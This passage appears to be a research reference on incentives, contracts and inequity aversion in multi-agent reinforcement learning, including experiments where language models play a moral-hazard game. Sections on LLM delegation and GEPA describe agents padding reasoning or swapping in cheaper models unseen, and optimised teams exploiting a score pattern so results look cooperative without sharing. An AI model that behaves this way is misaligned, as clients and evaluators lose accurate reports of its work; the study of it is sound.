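Suppose a LASE agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where its partner's choice determines whether it gets 3 or 0. If it expected the partner to cooperate half the time and the partner cooperates, the weight is (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5, so it gives the partner half of its 3 points. If it was 90% sure the partner would cooperate, the weight is (3 − 2.7)/3 = 0.1. The numerator is the same comparison used in COMA, and it has the same drawback when used as a wage.

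At the end of training in the experiments, agents were still giving away about 7% of their reward in a multi-step Stag Hunt, 22% in a coin-collecting game and 35% in Cleanup. One possible reason is that LASE predicts other agents' actions with a network trained on its own pre-sharing rewards, so it may underestimate how much they help.

Pairs of LASE agents cooperated about 93% of the time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish learners always defected. With four agents in Cleanup, one did all the cleaning, ate no apples and received the largest gifts. The group scored 0.80 on an equality scale where 1 means equal rewards. Four agents trained on a team reward scored 0.50 but collected more in total. LIO did worse than LASE in all four grid games.

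Kong and colleagues also placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners in Cleanup, and its gifts led one of them to clean. In the same situation, an agent trained on the team reward did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. When its partners were scripted, LASE gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only went after apples.

### Exchange rules from 2026

Fixed or learned incentives can stop working when the scale of the rewards changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperated much less after the researchers rescaled the payoffs without changing their order.

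Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. Suppose a defector reports 4 to a cooperator that has been earning 0. The difference is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating then earns 3 or 4, and defecting earns 0 or 1. Cooperating is still better if every payoff is multiplied by ten.

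DRIVE agents don't learn to share, because the algorithm makes the exchange for them. A defector that stopped reporting its reward would avoid the penalty, so the rule works only if agents can't opt out. The token exchange that worked best in the quantum-circuit study by Kölle and colleagues is also built into the algorithm. Agents automatically send a token when they are doing well, and the recipient's reply adds to or subtracts from the sender's reward. In the best version, both agents cooperated in over 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

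The table compares who pays under each method.

| Method | Who pays | Does the total stay the same? | Did giving last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly gifts | The giver | Yes | No |
| Gifts from a budget | Nobody | No, it grows | No |
| LIO | The giver, with a weight of zero or near zero in two of three games | No, it grows | Yes |
| Traded shares | Both agents, by swapping | Yes | Yes, in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
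| LASE | The giver | Yes | Yes, by rule |
| DRIVE | The better-off agent | Yes, with two agents | Yes, by rule |

A recipient can also gain more from a gift than the giver loses, as when someone lends a tool they aren't using. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models such rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reward raises the group's total payoff whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses, but how far the giver falls behind depends only on the giver's loss. Giving can therefore die out even when the gift is very valuable, if the giver loses a lot by it.

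### Gifts that nobody sees

Agents can fail to learn to share even when the one sharing loses nothing. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave each of two agents a locked door, with a single key between them. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. The researchers named the task after Manitokan, effigies where Indigenous people of the North American plains left goods for others.

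Agents trained with any of the nine algorithms tested, including COMA, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With some algorithms, agents still learned to open their own doors, but with VDN, QMIX and COMA they did badly even at that. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

Telling each agent its own previous action helped, because it let the agent connect dropping the key with the later reward. Even then, the more sophisticated methods failed. Only the simplest method, a plain policy gradient with a separate learner for each agent, succeeded more often than random play, and its results varied widely.

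Malenfant and Richards trace some of this variation to the partner's learning. The value of dropping the key depends on what the partner will do with it, which changes as the partner learns. They correct the learning step for this, using the agent's own policy as a stand-in for its partner's. Agents with this correction succeeded more consistently than those without it, and were more stable than agents using LOLA, an earlier method that, like LIO, takes the partner's learning step into account. However, the correction requires knowing which part of the reward is collective, and the main experiments involved only two agents.

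## Can contracts and payment rules stop free-riding?

Contracts can stop free-riding if payments can depend on what each agent did. But if payments can depend only on the team's total output, and must add up to exactly that total, no payment rule can get every member to work as hard as would be best for the team. The team can then let an outsider keep some of the output, find out more about who did what, or accept some loss.

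### Why shares of the output are not enough

Moral hazard arises when effort is burdensome and unobservable, and its benefits go largely to others. Suppose two agents split their output equally. An agent that works puts in effort worth 0.6 and adds 1 to the output, so if both work they produce 2 from effort worth 1.2, for a surplus of 0.8. But each gets back only 0.5 of the 1 it adds by working. It is 0.1 better off idling, whatever the other does, so neither works.

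A cleverer rule doesn't help. Let s_A(x) and s_B(x) be what the agents receive when the output is x. For both to work, idling has to cost each of them at least the 0.6 it saves:

s_A(2) − s_A(1) ≥ 0.6 and s_B(2) − s_B(1) ≥ 0.6

Their combined payments would have to fall by at least 1.2 when output falls from 2 to 1. But budget balance requires payments to add up to exactly what the team produced, so they fall by only 1. The rule also can't punish just the idler, because output is 1 whoever idled.

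Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) established the general result for members who choose how much effort to put in. Effort is efficient when the last bit of it costs as much as it adds to the output. A self-interested member stops when the last bit costs as much as the member gets back from it. These points coincide only if each member receives the full value of any extra output, so that s_i′(x) = 1 for everyone. With n members these slopes would add up to n, but budget balance requires them to add up to 1.

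This short proof covers only payments that change smoothly with output, as the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) point out. It doesn't exclude rules with a sudden jump, such as a bonus for reaching a target, but Border's full proof does, using the same reasoning as the two-agent example. Suppose output falls slightly short of the efficient level, by ε. Any one member could have caused this by cutting its effort, and would have saved about ε. To deter them all, the rule has to take about ε from each of the n members, or nε in total, but the team has only ε less to divide.

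The result rules out full efficiency, but members may still put in some effort. If working had cost 0.4 in the example, an equal split would have been enough to motivate it. The loss can be large in bigger teams. If each member's effort e adds e to the output and costs that member e²/2, the efficient level is 1, but a member of a ten-person team with equal shares chooses 0.1. The team then achieves 19% of the maximum surplus.

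### An outsider who breaks the budget

Holmström proposes giving up budget balance and letting an outsider keep part of the output. In a version that Border describes, each member receives a fixed bonus if the output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, the outsider could pay each agent 0.7 if the output is 2 and keep the remaining 0.6. An agent that idles would then save 0.6 in effort but lose the 0.7 payment.

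As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist so that someone can monitor the members of a team. Holmström replied that the essential part is having an owner who does no work, rather than monitoring, because such an owner can make it possible to threaten to withhold pay. This gives these firms an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the workers.

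Difference rewards break the budget too, which is harmless in training. With real money, the remedy has several weaknesses.

One problem is that the outsider earns more when the team fails. If one agent idles, the output is 1 and the outsider keeps all of it, instead of the 0.6 left after paying both bonuses. The outsider could secretly offer one agent 0.2 to idle. That agent would accept, because it would gain only 0.1 by working, and the outsider would keep 0.8. The other agent would have spent 0.6 and received nothing. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) uses this kind of problem to explain why firms rely more on supervision than on such schemes, although supervision costs more. Members who suspect such a deal have less reason to work.

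Both agents idling is also an equilibrium under the bonus. An agent that expects its partner to idle will idle too, because it would spend 0.6 on working and still miss the target.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the remedy doesn't generally produce efficient effort when members are risk-averse. But risk aversion also makes a different contract possible, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre". When output is low, the contract fines every member except one, who is chosen at random and collects the fines. The payments still add up to the output, but each member fears the lottery because a risk-averse person minds a large loss more than they value an equally large gain. The contract can therefore discourage free-riding within a balanced budget, though few people would want to work under it.

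### Better information about who did what

Holmström's proof depends on the fact that any member could have caused a shortfall, so measuring more than one aspect of the team's output can help. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for when it does. Suppose that each of n members chooses a single level of effort and the team's output has m separately measured parts. If n/(n − 1) is less than m, an efficient rule with a balanced budget nearly always exists, and otherwise it almost never does. Two measures are therefore enough for a team of three or more, but a team of two needs three. For example, if a software team measures both the features it ships and the errors in them, a lazy coder will usually affect those two measures differently than a lazy tester would.

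In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that a new signal improves a contract if and only if it reveals something about the agent's action that the existing measures don't. For example, if locking the door makes burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest, because the size of the loss contains no further information about whether the customer locked the door. A noisy signal can still be useful, so a rough estimate of each agent's contribution may improve a contract even if it would be a poor basis for one by itself.

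In the same lecture, Holmström concludes from 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial rewards inside firms are often harmful, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. At the bank Wells Fargo, for example, bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Comparing colleagues' performance filters out luck that affects them all, but it can discourage them from helping each other or encourage them to collude.

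### Asking the members

Teammates often know who worked even if nobody else does, but they also have a stake in how the reward is divided. Economists call a division rule impartial if no member's report affects that member's own share.

Suppose that A, B and C have 1 to divide, and each reports how much the other two contributed relative to each other. A's share is

1 / (1 + b + c)

where b is B's contribution relative to A's, as reported by C, and c is C's contribution relative to A's, as reported by B. The other two shares work the same way. If all the reports describe equal contributions, each member gets a third. If A then changes its report to make C's contribution twice as large as B's, B gets 1/4 and C gets 2/5, but A still gets 1/3.

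These shares add up to 59/60, because the reports now contradict one another. Whenever that happens with three members, some of the money is left over, so the team again needs an outsider or has to waste it. No other impartial rule that follows the reports when they agree can avoid this. Whatever B and C report, A could have made a report that agreed with theirs. Since A's report can't affect A's share, the rule has to give A the share that the other two reports imply.

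A team of four can pay out its entire reward by ignoring one member's report and giving that member whatever is left after the other three are paid. Each of those three receives a share based on the reports of the other two. The member who receives the remainder can be chosen at random.

Impartiality gives members no reason either to lie about their colleagues or to tell the truth. It therefore relies on members to be honest when they have nothing to gain from lying. They must also have seen what the others did, and must not secretly agree to praise each other.

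A scheme can reward honesty directly by paying evaluators for agreeing with one another, but paying the same for every match can encourage false reports. Suppose that 90% of work is good, and two evaluators each judge work correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. An evaluator that judges a piece of work poor should still expect a 62% chance that the other judged it good, so it does better to report "good". Paying more for a match on the rarer verdict can fix this. If a match on "poor" pays 3.85 and a match on "good" pays 1.35, each evaluator does best by reporting honestly when the other does. But whoever sets these payments has to know how common each verdict is, and both evaluators could earn more by always reporting "poor".

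### Formal contracts in Markov games

When everyone can see who did what, a contract can punish only the free-rider. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this reference, for example, a contract could require a defector to pay t to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | t, 4 − t |
| **Defect** | 4 − t, t | 1, 1 |

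Any t above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does. When both cooperate, nobody pays, whereas under reward exchange the players always hand over part of their rewards.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extends this to Markov games. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets transfers between the agents for each combination of state and actions. The transfers always add up to zero. The contract can also include a payment on signing. If every other agent accepts, the contract applies throughout the game; otherwise, they play without one. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what they earn from it.

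Under the paper's main theorem, if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onward. This excludes empty threats, such as refusing to clean the river even when a contract makes cleaning profitable.

The proof shows that a selfish proposer will want the agents' total reward to be as large as possible. The other agents will reject a contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can get at most the best possible total minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can reach this limit by fining any agent that departs from the best joint plan and collecting the gains through the signing payment.

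In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is offered a contract would earn 1 without it and 3 with it, so the proposer can charge that player 2 for signing. The proposer then gets 5 and the other player gets 1, which gives the proposer all of the benefit of cooperation. Christoffersen and his co-authors suggest limiting the transfers where this would be unfair, although a limit might also lower the players' combined reward.

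The theorem doesn't contradict Holmström's result, even though the payments balance, because it assumes full observability. The contract's payments depend on the state and everyone's actions, so both must be observable. A simpler contract based only on states is enough if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan. Agents in the hidden-gifts game described earlier couldn't write either kind of contract for themselves, because they can't see who left the key.

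The theorem also requires a single proposer. With two or more, the agents can end up with less than the best possible total. It also assumes perfect enforcement, since agents can't choose to break a contract.

### Training agents to use contracts

Agents may not learn to find an optimal contract even when one exists. Early in training, agents respond badly to every contract, so the proposer can't tell good ones from bad ones and may settle on a poor one. Christoffersen and colleagues address this with MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning). For the first nine-tenths of training, MOCA imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn how to play under each. It then freezes their play and trains them only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

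The researchers tested MOCA with two, four and eight agents in five games. Each contract had a single adjustable number. In Cleanup, it set the payment, up to 0.2, that an agent received from the other agents for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, it set the fine, up to 10, for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

Another game, Emergency Merge, shows why payments can achieve more than promises. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars approaching a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1, so the group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but the cars lose by doing so. They would refuse to commit to giving way for nothing, but a contract lets the ambulance pay them for it.

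In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MOCA reached the best possible total reward at all three group sizes. In Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge, it usually did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and often much better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who rarely got in each other's way, so ordinary selfish agents did best. Agents that could only give gifts did much worse than MOCA in the games with a strong dilemma.

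Beating a single controller doesn't mean that MOCA came close to the optimum, because the controller is hard to train when the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a simple public-goods game, the controller beat MOCA, while an ordinary learning algorithm that chose its own contracts from the start did well.

The researchers also designed the contracts by hand and already knew which behaviour to pay for or fine. In a task where this is less obvious, someone would first have to work out which actions cause the harm, which is a credit assignment problem.

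### Paying an agent whose methods are hidden

A client that delegates a task to an AI agent usually sees only the result, so it can't tell which language model the agent used or how long the model reasoned. If the client pays by the token, the agent has an incentive to pad its reasoning or to use a cheaper model than the client expects.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study contracts that instead give the agent a share α of the value of its output. The quality from model m after x tokens is

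q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the best the model can do and k is how fast it gets there. Each token costs the agent c. It keeps buying tokens until another would cost more than its share of the improvement, which gives a quality of M(1 − τ/α), with τ = c/(Mk). If the share is below τ, it doesn't pay the agent to do anything.

The client keeps (1 − α) of the value, and with a single model its best offer is α = √τ. If τ is 0.04, it should offer 20%. The agent then delivers 80% of the model's maximum quality, compared with 96% if it received the whole value of its work, and the total surplus is about 11.5% below the best possible. The client doesn't offer more because a larger share would cost it more than the improvement is worth to it. This is Holmström's conflict in a team of two where only one member works.

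When the agent can also choose between a cheap and an expensive model, it can switch abruptly from the cheap one to the expensive one once its share passes a threshold. The client may therefore need to offer more than √τ to get the better model.

Sreenivas and Larson estimated M and k for several open models and predicted the switching point for each pair. They then let a simple learning algorithm choose the model and token budget by trial and error. The table shows the results for MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

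| Cheap and expensive model | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma 4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |

For another pair, the predicted share was 1.33, so no contract could have made the better model worthwhile. The algorithm learned to always use the cheaper one.

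The predictions were usually within 10 to 15% of what the algorithm learned, but the test conditions favored the theory. The researchers gave the algorithm inputs with the same mathematical form as the theory and chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur. They also assumed that the client can check quality for free, which is true of mathematics problems with known answers but not of most work that people delegate.

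### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether language models respond to such incentives, using a game built on Holmström's model. Malenfant also co-wrote the hidden-gifts study.

Two agents each have a case with several options, and each option has a visible score. One option in each case is secretly unsafe, and each agent tries to choose the highest-scoring safe option in its own case. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can pay 0.10 to query its partner's case, which also means giving up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering an easy question. It can then post an anonymous warning for its partner. Finally, each agent chooses an option, earning 0.15 if its own choice is correct and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly.

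The querying agent bears the whole cost, and the information helps only its partner. If warnings always get through and an agent without one chooses wrongly, the payoffs are:

| | Partner queries | Partner answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Answer the question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Both agents do best if both query, but each is better off querying only if its partner is more than 90% likely to query too.

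To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the tested model queried and failed if it didn't. The success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Querying therefore gained the model α and cost it the 0.35 it could have earned plus the query cost k. It should query if

α > 0.35 + k

If a query costs 0.10, the model needs a share of at least 45% to break even. With a smaller share, it loses money on the query, even though the team gains more than the query costs.

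Each model made 3,015 decisions at nine query costs. Malenfant found the share at which the model queried half the time and compared it with the predicted threshold. The table gives the average error, followed by how often the model queried when its share was just below, at and just above that threshold.

| Model | Average error | 0.05 below | At the threshold | 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
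| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share and cost, so they have no threshold to measure. Muse still queried more often when its share was larger, but Fable's behaviour barely changed.

Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lost it money, and Opus in 46.3%. Both understood the payoffs, since they answered every comprehension question correctly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Opus's small average error is misleading because it queried in only 14.8% of decisions just below the threshold, so it must have helped more often when helping cost it more.

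Fable's generosity doesn't carry over to the full game either, where it played with an unscripted partner. It queried in 26.7% of cases at the standard cost of 0.10, in 5.6% at 0.15 and never at 0.40. Its teams failed at every cost. Because the payoffs were only text in a prompt, the choices in both settings show how a model weighs its instructions, not what it would give up.

GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated more in the full game than its own payoff justified. Once a query costs more than 0.15, an agent earns more by answering the question than by querying, even if its partner queries, but both agents still gain from querying together until the cost reaches 0.30. At costs between 0.20 and 0.30, Sol queried in 70% to 80% of cases. At 0.40, it queried in only 4.4%.

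Larger groups affected the models differently. With ten agents in a ring, each able to warn the next, Sol still queried 96% of the time and 68.9% of its teams succeeded. Opus's query rate fell from 90% with two agents to 14.7% with ten. This drop isn't necessarily selfish, because a single missing warning makes the whole team fail. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if each of the nine other agents is about 99% likely to query.

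Many smaller models failed for reasons unrelated to incentives. Gemma-2-2B queried in 77.8% of cases, but its queries led to a warning and a correct choice in only 9.2%. It would look like a free-rider to anyone who saw only the team's results.

### Team success without help

A team can also succeed without helping. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions after seeing its past attempts and their scores. GEPA raised Muse's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

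Muse had found that the highest-scoring option in the game was always the unsafe one, so an agent could choose the next best. When Malenfant removed this pattern without changing the instructions, team success fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% for Muse with its original instructions. When the lowest-scoring option became the unsafe one instead, team success fell to 0%, compared with 100% for Muse with its original instructions.

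While the pattern holds, querying is wasteful and the optimised team is right to skip it, so this isn't free-riding in the usual sense. The danger is that, until conditions change, its score looks identical to that of a team that shares information. All three of Claude Opus 4.8's optimised prompts reached 100%. With one, the team queried every time and kept succeeding in the altered games, but with the other two it hardly queried and failed just as Muse had.

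Malenfant's response is CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), which changes what the optimiser learns from. It creates four versions of each game that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible scores can succeed in all of them. It then replays each version with and without the query and calculates

value of the query = team score with it − best team score without it

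This is a difference reward for a piece of information. An agent gets credit only if it queries in all four versions and the query raises the score in every one. CREDIT first trains querying, warning and using warnings separately, then together.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried, passed on the warning and succeeded in every test game, with or without the pattern. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B's team success rate in the original game was 42.2% with CREDIT, compared with 2.9% under ordinary GEPA. Many of its remaining failures came from agents that didn't pass on warnings or act on them.

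The credit formula itself may have contributed little to CREDIT's success. If one agent skips its query and its partner happens to guess correctly, the team scores 0.775, compared with 0.55 when both query. The query therefore has a negative value in that version and earns no credit in any version. This happened in the final training stage for all three of Opus's prompts, and CREDIT accepted them with a credit of zero. Their success must have come from other parts of the method, such as the matched versions and the separate training stages.

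CREDIT made the models reliable helpers, but they kept querying even when help wasn't worth requesting. When the lowest-scoring option is the unsafe one, an agent can safely choose the highest-scoring one without a warning. Opus still queried every time in this case, though none of its queries raised the team's score.

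## How does inequity aversion change cooperation?

Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards, can make cooperation worthwhile without any payments between agents. It changes how an agent values what it earns, whereas a contract changes the earnings themselves. But inequity aversion only gives an agent a reason to cooperate with others who cooperate, so mutual defection remains possible. In experiments, its effect has depended on the game and on how many agents are inequity-averse.

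### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Most of this work builds on a model of how people behave in economic experiments. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, define the utility of player i in a group of n as

U_i = x_i − [α / (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β / (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own payoff and the sums run over the other players j. The parameter α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, the loss of utility from earning less than others. The parameter β measures advantageous inequity aversion, the loss of utility from earning more. Researchers loosely call them envy and guilt, and the words serve here only as labels for the two terms.

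A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1, the player is willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they assume that β is below 1. They put no upper limit on α. With α = 4, a player who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, since people in experiments tend to mind being behind more than being ahead.

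In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this reference, the row player's utilities become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −4α |
| **Defect** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 while the other earns 0, so guilt lowers its utility by 4β. Cooperating is better if β is above 1/4. A player who cooperates with a defector earns 0, less than the 1 it would get by defecting, and envy at being 4 behind lowers its utility further. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives the same result for any Prisoner's Dilemma. The guilt threshold is the gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the resulting gap in payoffs, and no player with these preferences cooperates with a player who is certain to defect.

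Enough guilt therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, and the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

pβ − (1 − p)α > 1/4

With β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), the player needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. That threshold rises to 75% with α = 0.5 and to 83% with α = 1.

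In larger groups, one selfish member can make everyone else defect too. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 and cooperating gives each of the other two 1.5. If all three players have a guilt weight β above 0.4, nobody gains by defecting alone. But suppose one player is selfish and always defects. If the other two cooperate, they earn 1.5 each and the selfish player earns 4. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns 2.5, the same as the selfish player, and the remaining cooperator earns 0. With an envy weight of α, the switch adds 1 to its payoff and removes 1.25α of envy, but adds 1.25β of guilt. Cooperating is better only if β exceeds α by more than 0.8, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out, so both of the others defect.

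Fehr and Schmidt describe this kind of collapse in public goods games, but also the reverse, in which a few inequity-averse players get a selfish majority to contribute. The ability to punish free-riders makes a large difference because it gives players who are behind an alternative to defecting.

### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues extended the model to Markov games, where agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one three steps later, a comparison at each step would find inequality twice, although the agents are doing equally well. The researchers therefore compared running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

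e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how quickly past rewards fade from the total. If γλ were 0.96, an apple would add 1 to the total when eaten and still count for about two-thirds ten steps later. At every step, an agent received its own reward minus the envy and guilt calculated from these totals. Each agent could see everyone's total.

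The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the penalty for a lead recurs at every step until the lead fades. With γλ at 0.96, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone else brings a penalty of 0.05 immediately and about 1.25 in total, ignoring discounting, which is more than the reward for the apple.

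The repeated penalty also matters for the theoretical argument in the paper's appendix that guilt can make cooperation more rewarding than defection even in the short run, before defection has done any visible damage. In the short run, a defector's lead over a cooperator is what it gained by defecting. A single guilt penalty of β times that lead can outweigh the gain only if β is above 1, outside Fehr and Schmidt's range. Repeated penalties can do so with a much smaller β. (The appendix swaps the symbols, using α for guilt and β for envy.)

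Hughes and colleagues first checked that the agents behaved as intended in simple two-player games with a button. Agents with guilt gave the other player apples, even when this left fewer for themselves. Agents with envy destroyed apples belonging to a richer player, although they gained nothing. Selfish agents never pressed the button.

In Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents, guilt and envy had nearly opposite effects.

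| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement if most agents have it | Small improvement even if all five have it |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement even if only one agent has it, but heavy losses from fines |

In groups where all five agents had guilt, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt gives a clear signal in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. The signal is noisy in Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples alone and who is ahead depends on a rapidly changing arrangement of apples.

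Envy affects cooperation by giving agents a reason to punish others. An agent that fines another loses 1 reward and takes 50 from its target. In a two-player game, an agent with α = 5 that is one apple behind would gain 5 by closing the gap, which is more than the 1 it loses by issuing the fine. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead are usually those that overpick, so they are fined at the right time, and a single envious agent can protect the orchard for everyone. But each successful fine lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples, and the researchers call the result grossly inefficient. In Cleanup, fining an agent for being ahead doesn't teach it to clean.

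### Timing and exploitation

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion helps mainly with credit assignment over time. Selfish agents have trouble connecting a ruined orchard with the apples they ate hundreds of steps earlier, whereas guilt and envy penalties apply as soon as one agent gets ahead. When the researchers delayed these penalties to test this, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest.

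The test shows that timing is essential, but it is weaker evidence about why. Learning algorithms have trouble with any delayed signal, so a delay would have made the penalty less effective even if the penalty worked purely by changing the agents' incentives. Inequity aversion probably both changes which behaviour is most rewarding and makes that behaviour easier to learn.

Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. An agent with guilt cleans when it is ahead of others, and a selfish agent can eat the apples that result. The three-player example above has the same problem. Envy works when fewer agents have it because envious agents punish free-riders directly, provided that the game gives them a way to do so.

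### Valuing others' rewards directly

An agent can also care about how much others earn without comparing it with its own reward. The simplest version, a prosocial reward, adds w times the others' average reward to the agent's own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w, compared with 4 for defecting. Cooperating with a defector is worth 4w, compared with 1 + w for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if w is above 1/3, which is also the ratio of reward given away to reward kept when players keep three-quarters of their reward.

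Unlike inequity aversion, a prosocial reward can therefore remove the bad equilibrium. But the agent then keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, earning 0 while the partner earns 4.

Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, describes the balance between one's own reward and others' as an angle φ. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues use, the agent values

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' average reward

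At 0°, the agent is indifferent to others' rewards, and at 45° it weights its own rewards and theirs equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes dominant above about 18°. Mohamed and colleagues add this value to the agent's ordinary reward, which raises the angle needed for cooperation to become dominant.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave different orientations to agents in the same population. In two Markov games, these agents developed more general and better-performing policies than agents from populations with a single orientation. Hughes and colleagues had noted that designers also have to get the mix of preferences in a group right.

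### Combining altruism and fairness

Some researchers build both concerns into one formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use

u = [w × (own reward)^ρ + (1 − w) × (other's reward)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, so only the total matters. (The paper says that the concern for fairness disappears at ρ = 0, but the formula shows that this happens at ρ = 1.) As ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value, until eventually only the lower reward counts.

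The researchers chose w = 0.3 for their experiments, with ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and ρ = 0.6 in Harvest. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, these settings give:

| ρ | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.20 | 2.80 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.54 | 2.21 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1 |

A stronger concern for fairness makes both exploiting a partner and being exploited less attractive. When ρ is below about 0.26, defecting is again the best reply to a defector, so mutual defection is again an equilibrium. An agent that cares enough about equality will defect against a defector even if it is otherwise very altruistic.

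Wei and colleagues tested two agents in a version of Cleanup where cleaning attempts failed half the time. The table shows averages over ten training runs, and an equality score of 1 means equal rewards.

| Agents trained on | Total reward per game | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Team average | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
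| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

Agents trained on the team's average reward always split into a cleaner and an eater, which was less equal and less productive in this experiment than sharing the work. The advantage of sharing the work may be smaller when cleaning is easier. When the researchers removed the random failures, both agents with the combined preference cleaned in only six of ten runs.

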